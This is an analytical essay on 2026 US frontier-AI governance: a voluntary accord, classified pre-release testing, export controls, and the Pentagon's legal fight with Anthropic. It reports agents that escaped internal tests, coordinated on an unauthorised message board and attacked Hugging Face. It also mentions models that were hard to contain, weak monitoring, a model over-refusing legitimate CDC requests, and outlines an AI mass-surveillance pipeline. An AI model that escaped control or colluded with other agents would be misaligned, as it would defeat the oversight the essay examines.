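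Amodei agrees that companies should not have the final say. He asked governments to require the other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators. But he also wanted companies to set standards together while they waited for legislation, because "passing laws can take time" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). That delay is a reasonable defence of temporary standards, as long as a legislature eventually replaces or approves them.

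The White House chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei, signed on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of control: each company monitors its models, assigns an internal team to check the monitoring, brings in an independent auditor, and has a board committee oversee the process. Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump still predicted that the competition would have a winner and a loser, and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super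 intelligence’ accord*.

The accord provides for explanation and some independent judgement, but nobody outside a company can punish it for ignoring an auditor. Companies can also withdraw from the accord, whereas a constitution binds those who hold power whether or not they agree. In his November essay, Amodei asked for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace development. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

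The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of this but doubts that the audits would be strict enough. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept another for its own use. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined it. The answer would show whether competition with China is the real obstacle or Amodei would want to continue anyway for the benefits.

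Anthropic can follow most of the November principles without Congress, and it has begun to do so. It cannot impose the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons on its own, because they restrict the government. Unless Congress enacts those limits or courts rule that existing law already requires them, a company can only write them into its contracts and refuse to sell to agencies that reject them.

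## Classified testing of frontier models: who may know what the government knows

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites AI companies to let American security agencies test their most capable models before release. The order is public, but the tests are classified, and the White House has refused to publish the rules under which companies take part. It is easy to defend keeping the tests secret, because they measure how well a model can break into computers, and an adversary who read them would learn what American defenders look for. Secrecy is harder to defend for the rules, since they affect which models people can use and who gets them first.

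### What the order set up

In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the makers of major operating systems and browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An early draft of Trump's AI executive order would have made testing of such models compulsory, and the version he was due to sign on 21 May gave the government 90 days with each one. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* reports that he postponed the signing because he did not want to impede the American lead over China. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the period fell to 30 days.

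The argument about competition thus cut testing time by two thirds before anyone had run a test. A longer wait would have cost companies revenue and kept the models from defenders who needed them, but by ChinaTalk's estimates it might not have reduced the American lead.

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out the process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified benchmarks, which are standard tests, of what a model can do in attacking and defending software.
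2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and determines the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model under development is covered.
4. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

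A further clause states that the section does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, and the order cites none. Another essay in Just Security considers the benchmark a sound foundation for a compulsory system that Congress might create, because such a system would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous.

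In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) explains that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. She objects to the order's omissions, including an unclassified summary for Congress and a role for the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies on Congress's behalf. The order also does not settle what happens if the 30 days run out while the testers and the developer still disagree, so on paper the developer may release the model anyway.

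The choice of agency also affects how much the public learns. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had been the government's main testing unit, and it shared information about models' capabilities with the public. Gizmodo reported in June that the White House had weakened the center. The order gives the leading role to an intelligence agency and only a consultative role to Commerce.

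### Voluntary on paper

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, against Anthropic. Its Bureau of Industry and Security directed the company to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Another company had apparently warned officials of a way round the models' restrictions on finding vulnerabilities. *Complaint* (2026), which the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit to obtain the testing rules, reports that Anthropic suspended access worldwide within ninety minutes and that no administration had previously used this export-control power to control access to an AI model. It also reports that the government then let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, without naming them or explaining how it had chosen them, and lifted all the controls on 30 June.

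On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to limit the release. The administration approved a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, whatever the order's wording. The Center, a left-leaning think tank and firm critic of Trump, concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

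Its evidence comes from two episodes within a month, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be careful. Still, a company will struggle to refuse a government that has just shut down a competitor's product in an afternoon. As long as the rules are secret, outsiders cannot tell a security decision from a favour or a punishment. The Center imagines the government choosing the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, as a trusted partner before an election. There is no sign that this has happened. The worry extends beyond the left. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute also told The Register that officials could use partner selection against companies in conflict with the administration.

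### What the White House has disclosed

The order gave officials 60 days to write the rules, which it calls a voluntary framework. On 3 August an official said they had met the deadline. But according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework. The official did not claim the framework was classified, and said only that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, which meant that allied governments did not know them either.

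The threshold is classified too, and the public has seen no results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor the companies have to release results, or even say who took part. Sam Altman volunteered in September that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model and called the process "productive". Relying on such announcements is risky because a company is much more likely to mention a review that went well.

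More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. In October two Democratic senators asked how far the industry had influenced it, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. By then Protect Democracy had sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, with exceptions. It wanted the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants, the criteria for access and the legal basis. The White House's defence, reported in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, is that parts of the evaluation must stay secret and that security tests may contain classified information. That is a good reason to withhold the tests, but Protect Democracy did not ask for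 them.

On 30 October the government withheld every record it had found, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index of the 30 records, which total 60 pages. The framework takes up seven pages, a draft of the executive order takes up another seven, and the other 46 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government argued that the partners' names came from the companies' confidential customer lists.

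The government withheld the framework partly under the exception for national security, which applies only to information that officials have properly classified. But in August an official had treated the same document as unclassified. The agencies may have classified it later, which federal rules sometimes allow even after someone has requested a record. Or the seven pages may include a few classified passages. In that case one would expect the government to black those out and release the rest, but it claimed that no part could be separated.

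The government's secrecy about its legal authority is harder to justify. It identified only one record, the draft order dated 24 May, and withheld it as internal deliberation and legal advice. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that this exception does not protect an agency's "working law", the rules it actually applies. But courts have sometimes let the government withhold legal opinions that no agency had formally adopted. A framework that companies are already using looks more like working law than a draft order does, though Protect Democracy would also have to overcome the national security claim. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these questions.

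The published order partly meets Thompson's test of disclosing the policy and withholding only the details. Citizens know that secret tests exist and which officials are responsible for them, but not the terms on which a company takes part or the legal basis the government claims for the scheme, which are part of the policy.

### The double black box

The leading study of this kind of problem is *The Double Black Box* (2025) by Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer. It mainly concerns AI that the government itself uses for intelligence and war. The outer box is the secrecy around national security, and the inner box is the AI system, since even its designers often cannot explain how it gets from input to output. An official with every necessary clearance may still not know why a system has marked someone as a threat.

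Deeks defends what she calls public law values, which require officials to act lawfully and competently, give reasons for their decisions, and answer for them. Citizens cannot enforce these values in secret programmes, so they depend on other people to do it. Each of these substitutes had difficulty doing this before AI, and AI makes it harder.

Congress can demand briefings and withhold funding, but few legislators understand machine learning, and a model update is much easier to miss than a new aircraft carrier. Judges rarely get a case because people seldom learn that a secret system has affected them, and if a system's decisions cannot be explained, a judge has little reasoning to review. Lawyers inside the agencies see more, but they must advise on whether a system will comply with the law before anyone has used it, and the answer may depend on engineering choices they are not trained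 to assess. Inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, investigate afterwards and need records that show how a decision was made. Fewer potential whistleblowers will be in a position to notice wrongdoing as software takes over more of the work.

Deeks also looks to technology companies, foreign allies and American states as checks on secrecy, because they can refuse to cooperate or attach conditions. The June order makes companies less useful in this role because it shares the secret with them. They helped to edit the framework, and the government cites their commercial confidentiality as a reason for withholding the names of trusted partners. Deeks's image also does not quite capture the tested models, because a private company owns the inner box and the government sees into it for a month at most.

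Deeks proposes treating the riskiest uses of AI like covert action, meaning operations abroad that the United States does not acknowledge. By law, the president must approve these operations in writing and report them to the intelligence committees of Congress. A similar statute for frontier models could require the NSA to tell a committee which models had crossed the threshold and what the government had asked their developers to do.

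Faiza Patel, who works on national security and civil liberties at the Brennan Center, puts less trust in the existing watchdogs. She and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union argued in *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* (2024) for an independent body to examine the agencies' use of AI, modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. On this view, Deeks's account starts too late, because oversight of secret programmes was inadequate before the agencies adopted AI, and teaching the same overseers about algorithms would not make them independent.

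Events since then support Patel's doubts but also raise problems for her solution. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general and removed the oversight board's three Democratic members, leaving it too few members to function fully. The Brennan Center reports that CISA, one of the agencies responsible for the new tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. A new board would need members whom the president could not dismiss at will, and it is doubtful that the courts would uphold that protection. Deeks's reporting duty depends less on who holds office in the executive branch, but it works only if Congress wants to read the reports.

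### The memorandum of 2024

President Biden ordered secret testing before President Trump did. Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, signed in October 2024, had a classified annex and told the NSA to develop classified tests of whether AI models could assist cyberattacks. The White House published a framework alongside the memorandum listing things that American agencies must not do with AI, but it published no such framework with Trump's June order.

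Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They could not let AI make the final decision on anyone's immigration status, or take humans out of the loop in a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. The framework also required safeguards for other uses that could seriously affect people, though an agency's chief AI officer could waive them. The executive was regulating itself, with the weaknesses Patel describes.

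The memorandum mostly governs how agencies use AI, while the June order governs how they test AI made by others. The comparison is still useful because it shows that a security agency can publish its rules. It is hard to see how the list of prohibitions helped China, since knowing that an American president will not delegate a nuclear decision to a machine does not teach an enemy how to defeat any weapon.

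The list may no longer bind anyone. In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order that had commissioned the memorandum and told officials to review everything done under it. He did not mention the memorandum itself, so its legal standing has been doubtful since. Even so, a legislator or journalist can ask any agency whether it still follows each item on the published list, which they cannot do for seven pages they have never seen.

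### Models that companies keep to themselves

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than those they sold, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The accounts come mostly from insiders, and outsiders can do little to check them.

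The June order does little about models that companies keep for themselves. Its 30 days count back from a planned release date, which these models don't have. Developers may ask whether an unreleased model is covered, but they don't have to. This is a serious omission, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were undergoing internal tests at OpenAI when they escaped.

So far, the public has learned about the inside of these companies mostly from the companies themselves and from evaluators they have admitted. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that OpenAI had invited in, published their own analysis the same day. From about 1,300 transcripts, they found that some 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of those agents took part in the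 attack. Protect Democracy contrasts this openness about an actual cyberattack with the government's silence about its procedures.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

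A redacted report can still inform readers about the evidence it withholds. On 20 October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low. METR tentatively agreed, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But it disclosed that examples missing from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government inspector could similarly tell citizens that the results of a classified test were less reassuring than the public evidence, without revealing those results.

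However, these evaluators depend on the companies' consent and have no power to stop anything. The companies that signed September's White House accord have also agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports these dates but no commitment to publish the auditors' findings. If companies keep their strongest models for internal use, Congress will need a right to information about the models they use internally as well as those they plan to sell.

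### What citizens could know without helping a rival

Most information about the tests is much more useful to a rival than to citizens, or the reverse. A rival wants to copy a capability, avoid detection or exploit a flaw before someone repairs it, while citizens want to know who decides, under what law, and whether the government treats companies equally.

| Information | Value to a rival | What the government could publish |
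|---|---|---|
| Test questions, and flaws that models find | High, because they show what defenders can detect and where systems are weak | The kinds of skill the tests cover, and each flaw once someone has repaired it |
| The exact threshold | Moderate, because a developer could train a model to score just below it | Who sets it, how often it changes, and a general description of the danger |
| A model's scores | Moderate before release, lower once anyone can test the model | Whether the model was covered, and a summary after release |
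| Names of trusted partners | Moderate while they have early access, because they become targets | The selection criteria immediately, and the names after general release |
| The framework and the participating companies | Low | Everything except passages that reveal classified tests |
| The legal authority | Almost none | All of it |

Intelligence officials would object that a rival can combine harmless facts into a harmful one. For example, a list of covered models would gradually reveal roughly where the threshold lies. This is a reasonable argument for delaying some disclosures, but William Colby made a similar one about the intelligence budget, and his prediction proved wrong. It is also a weak argument against publishing rules. Tech Policy Press argues that any trigger for review, public or classified, should take account of changes made after the initial training, how widely a model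 will be used, and whether people can download it. The government could confirm that its trigger covers these things without giving any numbers. Knowing a rival's legal procedures does not make a race more dangerous, even if knowing its capability can, as the racing model suggests.

Legislators could see more than the public, including the threshold. The government now decides what to classify, and does not need a rule like the one from 1946 that made atomic information secret from the moment it was created. In July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order had called for. An official acknowledged that it depended on temporary legal protections for companies that share information. Congress had to decide in the autumn whether to extend those protections, and Protect Democracy complained that it would be deciding without having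 seen the clearinghouse's terms. This resembles the votes on the atomic bomb in 1944, except that legislators now know the programme exists and can refuse to renew the protections until they have read the terms.

Secrecy can weaken a country's position in the competition. On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration asking for an unclassified explanation of its policy, with a classified annex if necessary. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they warned that customers who feared sudden interruptions to American models might choose Chinese ones instead. Their concern is plausible, since the June directive had just cut off users around the world without notice. Foreign governments have another reason to hesitate, because it was still unclear in October whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with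 them (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). An ally would want to know that before signing a contract to use American AI in its hospitals or army.

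## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a legal label that lets the government exclude a supplier. Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two federal courts, winning in one and losing in the other. The courts ruled on how the government had treated a supplier, not on whether the uses Anthropic had refused would be legal.

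### From contract to ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let military customers use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited the two uses now in dispute. The company could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it had no technical way to enforce its terms.

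That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic had different reasons for the two exceptions. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but it also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A more capable model might be reliable enough to remove the objection about weapons, but it would strengthen the legal objection to surveillance.

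Dario Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael later said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to phone them for permission if it needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

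On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Amodei's concerns were understandable, but that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

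At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that did business with the military to have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, his order would have barred even a caterer at an army base from using Claude to do its accounts.

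Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo Michael had written the day before. In it, Michael called Anthropic hostile and the risk unacceptable. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two courts

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, to keep foreign intelligence services and other enemies from tampering with sensitive military computer systems. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers information technology bought by any federal agency.

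| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Hearing for the supplier | The statute does not require one | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless the agency head finds an urgent need to act first |
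| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result for Anthropic | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September |

Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Congress required challenges under the 2018 act to go directly to the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Congress made no such rule for § 3252, so Anthropic challenged that designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, in an ordinary lawsuit in California. It filed both cases on 9 March. Appeals from Lin's court go to a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, so the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing her rulings and she did not have to wait for its decision.

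### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against most of them permanently on 27 August. Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. To prove retaliation, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can then win by proving that it would have done the same even without the speech.

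Much of the evidence came from the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memo said the risk had increased because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the military had accepted the two restrictions for two years and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

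The timing may also have a less damning explanation. The restrictions were old, but the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop them was new, and Hegseth acted when his deadline ran out. That could explain why he ended the relationship, but not why he tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, or why Trump's order covered agencies with no role in defence.

The government also changed its security argument during the case. The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted uncontested evidence that it cannot reach or alter a model after delivering it to the military. The government then said that its true concern was a future version that Anthropic might secretly have "poisoned". Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every new model and decides when to deploy it, and that other software suppliers could sabotage their updates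 too, so the only risk peculiar to Anthropic was that the Pentagon no longer trusted it.

Lin found that § 3252 concerns covert sabotage, not open disagreement about a contract. Hegseth had also skipped legally required safeguards. He had to tell Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, but his letters to the committees did not discuss any. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with the company. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic.

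She also held that the government had violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, because Hegseth acted on the accusations without giving Anthropic a chance to answer them. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the accusations only by suing. An earlier exchange of letters might have corrected the mistake about disabling Claude remotely.

Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, and she rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". When she asked at the hearing whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

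### The appeals court and the word "manipulate"

The D.C. Circuit was more cautious from the start. In April it declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Neomi Rao joined it; both are Trump appointees. Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented.

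The majority held that a company "manipulates" a product whenever it deliberately shapes what the product will do. By that definition, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse some tasks. Anthropic had argued that "manipulates" should be read in light of "sabotage" and "maliciously" earlier in the same list, but the majority did not think the word always implies a bad motive. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarises the resulting test as depending on what a supplier does to a product's function, not on why. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but he called the manipulation a "certainty" and not merely a risk because the company was open about its restrictions.

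On this reading, the two courts' interpretations of the statutes are compatible. Congress wrote "adversary" in the older statute and "any person" in the newer one, and judges normally assume that Congress chose different words for a reason. This is the majority's best textual argument, but it shows only that the newer statute can apply to an American company. For that to happen, the company must also do something the statute covers.

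Henderson answered that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as reported in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Her reading fits the purpose of a supply-chain law better. A buyer needs special powers against hidden defects because it cannot negotiate over defects it doesn't know about. The Pentagon knew about these restrictions and had been discussing them with Anthropic for months.

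The majority's definition is also very broad. Under it, a manufacturer manipulates its drones' function by programming them not to fly near airports, and so does every AI company that trains a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. An agency must still find that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would be enough. But if judges defer heavily to the agency on those questions too, the law does little to limit which suppliers the agency can exclude.

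Katsas's argument about future models was stronger. He said at the hearing that the AI of three months' time would be totally different from today's, so a court could not consider only the version the military had already tested. He warned in his opinion of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Training can affect behaviour in situations that testers did not think of. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic had to fix the problem. This risk is a good reason to test a model thoroughly or to choose another one, but any model can refuse a request unexpectedly, including those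 from companies without openly stated limits.

The majority also rejected the free speech and due process claims. Its conclusion on speech is harder to reconcile with Lin's ruling than its reading of the statute is, because Hegseth signed both designations of Anthropic on the same day and after the same dispute. Lin found that he was punishing speech, but the majority disagreed.

On due process, the 2018 act allows an agency to exclude a supplier before hearing from it if there is an urgent national security interest, and Hegseth declared that there was one. American forces were conducting operations at the time, which supports his claim. But the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and Michael was still trying to agree a contract the day after the designation, so the Pentagon could probably have sent Anthropic the memo and waited a week for a reply. In August the same appeals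 court had held, in a case concerning the Chinese company Hesai, that the Pentagon must ordinarily give a company notice and show it the unclassified evidence before labelling it a Chinese military company.

### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant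 it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed pro-executive rulings, which is suggestive evidence but a small sample.

Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat this exclusion as a current legal obligation. Lin's injunction also remains in force, so contractors can use Claude in their other business and Trump's order does not bind civilian agencies. The administration wanted some of Anthropic's technology throughout the dispute. In April, while its lawyers were calling the company untrustworthy, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model.

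### Should a supplier be able to restrict the military?

The Pentagon's position doesn't depend on Anthropic being disloyal. Voters elect the president and Congress, not Anthropic, to decide how the country defends itself. Amodei agreed in his February statement that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. A commander who plans an operation around an AI model has to know beforehand that it will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to one that supplies a critical system and "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. More than a dozen briefs supported Anthropic, including one from former heads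 of the armed services.

Other suppliers might forbid uses of AI that supporters of Anthropic's two restrictions would want to allow. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, saying he did not want his company to be complicit in a major escalation of the war. Even someone who thinks he was right might be uneasy that the decision was his. The owner of an AI company with business in China might one day refuse to let the United States use its model to defend Taiwan.

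However, a company that states its limits before signing a contract does not have a veto if the customer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A company would have a veto if it alone had a good enough model, or if the leading companies all agreed on the same restrictions. Either is possible because there are few frontier developers. The government therefore has a reason to maintain several suppliers, which Davidson and colleagues recommend anyway to make coups harder. A single national project would also prevent a veto, because it would leave no independent company that could refuse.

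The timing of a company's refusal also matters. Declining to sell leaves the army with the capabilities it already had, but disabling a system that soldiers already depend on could kill them. A rule against remote interference would be reasonable, and Anthropic could easily comply because it has no access to the models it has delivered. The phone call that Michael described comes closer to a veto, since soldiers might need an answer faster than a company could give one.

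Even if the Pentagon was right to insist on its clause, it could have protected itself by buying another product. Trump and Hegseth's measures were meant to drive away Anthropic's other customers too. Anthropic, the plaintiff, estimated that they would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and said that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it about them. Whatever Anthropic's actual losses, the measures are likely to affect other companies. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment. In a separate brief, 38 people working at AI companies warned that the government was discouraging debate among those best able to understand the technology. Citizens rely heavily on such people to learn what military AI can do, so punishing one of them for speaking weakens accountability as well as free speech.

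Even so, Anthropic is not a good guardian of civil liberties. It answers to its owners, it had already dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and it could still drop the last two. It cannot tell whether a military customer is obeying them. Its refusal may not have prevented any surveillance, because the Pentagon can use other companies' models. But the refusal did make public a clause that most citizens would otherwise never have heard of.

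### What "lawful" allows

One argument for Hegseth's clause is that elected legislators make the law, so a company that forbids something legal appears to be putting its own judgement above theirs. This argument is strong when legislators have considered a practice and chosen to permit it, but much weaker when the practice is legal only because nobody could do it when legislators wrote the law.

In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's location records from a phone company. But many phone apps also record where people go, and data brokers sell those records. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought such data, including data from Americans' phones, and that it did not believe it needed a warrant.

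Suppose an agency buys a year of location records for a city of a million adults. The records identify phones by number and contain no names. The agency then gives them to an AI model along with other things it can buy or look up, such as property records, voter registrations, shopping histories and public social media posts. The model could proceed as follows:

1. It finds where each phone spends the night and matches the address to a name.
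2. It lists the other places the phone goes regularly, such as a mosque, a cancer clinic or a trade union office.
3. It notes which phones were near a political demonstration, and which of them often meet outside work.
4. It writes a page on each person, with an estimate of how that person votes and how likely he or she is to organise a protest.

If a human analyst needed two hours for each person, the job would take a thousand analysts about a year. If the model needed one minute, a thousand copies could finish in under 17 hours. The agency would not have tapped a telephone or searched a house, and it could argue that every purchase was legal. Yet it would have a file on the religion, health and politics of everyone in the city, without suspecting any of them of anything. Most people used to be protected from this by the amount of work it took, as were the street-corner conversations in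 Amodei's January essay.

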